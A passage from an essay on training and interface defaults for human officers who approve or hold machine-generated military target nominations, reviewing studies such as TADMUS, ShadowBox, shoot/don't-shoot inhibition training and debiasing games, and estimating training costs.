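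Officers also learn a "quick test" for deciding whether to think further. They should do so only if there is time, the situation is uncertain or unfamiliar, and a mistake would have serious consequences. A lorry parked under a tarpaulin meets all three conditions. When a crew is raising a launch tube, there is no time, so the officer has to act on her best current account of what she sees. The test is much like the review rule for financial documents, in a form that an officer can remember.

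Cohen and colleagues object to training people in formal probability. They argue that a figure such as "70% hostile" averages out conflicts in the evidence that an experienced officer would investigate, and that nobody can picture or plan for an average. The objection is fair when an approver stops thinking once she has worked out a percentage. But their own test depends on knowing whether a case is uncertain. An officer who takes a score of 94 to mean near certainty will wrongly decide that the case isn't uncertain, a mistake the unit's tally would correct.

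In *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, Cohen, Freeman and colleagues tested critical thinking training for the US Army and found that it neither lowered officers' confidence in their evaluations nor made them oversensitive to new information. This is some evidence against the fear that critical thinking makes officers hesitate.

The training hours look modest. Johnston, Paris and Smith report in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training* that all the programme's training would have taken about twelve and a half hours. They cut it to five and a half for a final experiment: two and a half on decision skills, half an hour on teamwork, and two and a half in simulated scenarios. A tutorial on new decision-support software took another 45 minutes. But every participant already had at least 48 hours' experience on the simulator,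 so a force that budgets only for the course may be leaving out most of the preparation that makes it work.

Johnston and colleagues report that earlier experiments had shown better performance under stress with both the training and the software. Their final experiment was to compare eight teams that had both with eight that had neither. This comparison can show whether the combination works, but not how much of any improvement comes from the training.

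TADMUS resembles targeting in that officers had to decide quickly whether to attack something their equipment had detected. But they worked in a six-person team, defending their own ship against aircraft that might reach them within minutes. An approver with a list of parked vehicles is rarely in danger, and her task is more repetitive.

### Experts' reasons and shooting games

ShadowBox passes on experience using less of experts' time, because no expert has to be in the room. Trainees read a scenario, rank the possible actions and write down their reasons, then see how a panel of experts ranked the same actions and why. Neil Hintze, a New York fire officer, devised the method. Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, adapted it to help troops deal with civilians without antagonizing them.

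In their first evaluation, Klein and Borders had 59 Marines work through four written scenarios in about three hours and showed only some of the Marines the experts' answers. Those who saw the answers chose the experts' top option 46% of the time in their first scenario and 59% in their last, which Klein and Borders report as a 28% improvement. The Marines who received no feedback chose it 44% of the time in their last scenario.

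In the second evaluation, 30 soldiers spent an average of 47 minutes on tablets. Their overall score rose from 48% to 58%, a relative gain of 21%, though ten of them got worse. The evaluation had no comparison group, and all the soldiers did the scenarios in the same order, so an easier final scenario could explain some of the gain.

Trainees can also agree with the experts and still be wrong. Klein and Borders began with eight experts and dropped five whose answers did not fit the trust-building approach they wanted to teach. That was reasonable for their purpose, but another panel could have scored the same Marines very differently. A version of the training for targeting could also show trainees what each vehicle turned out to be.

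ShadowBox training was very different from approving nominations, because trainees had no machine recommendation to judge and were not under time pressure. Klein and Borders also did not test whether the training changed anyone's behaviour on the job. A force could still borrow the practice of comparing one's reasons with an expert's, which takes little equipment. *Using Tactical Decision Games* (2025) recommends short paper problems because full exercises take so much time and effort that officers get few repetitions.

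Other researchers have trained people to stop themselves from firing. Duke Today's *Brain Training May Help Avoid Civilian Casualties* (2015) describes an experiment in which Adam Biggs, Matthew Cain and Stephen Mitroff had 88 young adults play a shooting game on a Nintendo Wii. One group then did three one-hour sessions of exercises in withholding a response, while another practised visual search. When they played again, the first group shot fewer civilians and more of the right targets, but the visual search group did not improve. Hamilton, Lambert and colleagues later found benefits among trained police officers using live ammunition (*Can cognitive training improve shoot/don't-shoot performance?*, 2019).

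A stricter test was less encouraging. In *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?*, Harris, Wilson and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 73 students to six half-hour sessions of either inhibition training or a nearly identical task with no distraction to ignore. The training improved performance on a simple test with arrows but not on a computerised shoot/don't-shoot task. Only 49 students completed enough sessions for the main analysis, so the study could have missed a small benefit.

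Of these programmes, shooting training is the furthest from an approver's work. It helps people stop a movement within about half a second. Someone who wrongly approves a lorry as a target after thirty seconds has usually misjudged the evidence, and a faster reflex wouldn't correct that. The training might help approvers stop clicking "approve" before reading the row, but nobody seems to have tested this.

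### How long the training lasts

The best-known study of lasting protection against bias is by Carey Morewedge and colleagues (2015). People played a computer game or watched a video that taught them about several common biases. One session of the game cut biased answers by at least 31%, and the reduction was still at least 23% two months or more later. The video had a smaller effect, which hardly faded.

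Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) then tested whether such training carries over to a decision not presented as a test of bias. Graduate students solved a business case modelled on the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Those who had already taken the training were less likely to choose the option that matched the disastrous launch, though course timetables, not random assignment, determined who trained first. The case tested the tendency to look for evidence that confirms what one already believes, which is also a risk for an approver who has just read "launcher, 94".

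This is good evidence that a single session can matter weeks later, but it comes from people with time to think. The tutorial on turning probabilities into counts, whose effects lasted 15 weeks, has the same limitation. A 2021 review by Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet found only 12 suitable studies of whether the effects of debiasing training last, and only one that also tested them in a different setting. A force can reasonably plan on the effects lasting two or three months, then test its approvers.

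*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regular practice without the machine and planting errors to measure how many a reviewer catches. A force could use those results to decide when to retrain reviewers, which is better than picking an interval in advance.

### Paying for upkeep

In a hypothetical force with 200 approvers and a three-hour course, half the approvers change posts each year. Training their replacements takes 300 hours a year, and a one-hour refresher for the others adds 100. If the developer updates the software four times a year and each update requires a half-hour briefing for everyone, the briefings take another 400 hours, as much time as all the other training.

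The check on one nomination in five takes 12 minutes of the three approvers' combined time every hour. Training all three for three hours takes nine hours in total, only as much as they would spend on those checks in 45 hours of operations. But a force must find the nine hours in advance, perhaps before it knows which officers it will need.

A nudge takes much less time to set up. A programmer can set every row to "hold" by default in an afternoon, and an approver then makes one extra click for each vehicle she approves. The nudge needs no refresher training and works for an officer who arrived this morning. But the force has to keep it on every screen and check after each update that it is still there.

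Defaults matter most when approvers run out of time. At 300 nominations an hour, three approvers can properly review 72, and the other 228 get the default decision. In farm country, about 35 of those 228 would be launchers and 193 would be other vehicles. A "hold" default would leave the 35 launchers free to fire, while an "approve" default would strike them along with the 193 other vehicles. Training can't improve the decision on a nomination that nobody opens, but it can help approvers choose which 72 to open and judge those well.
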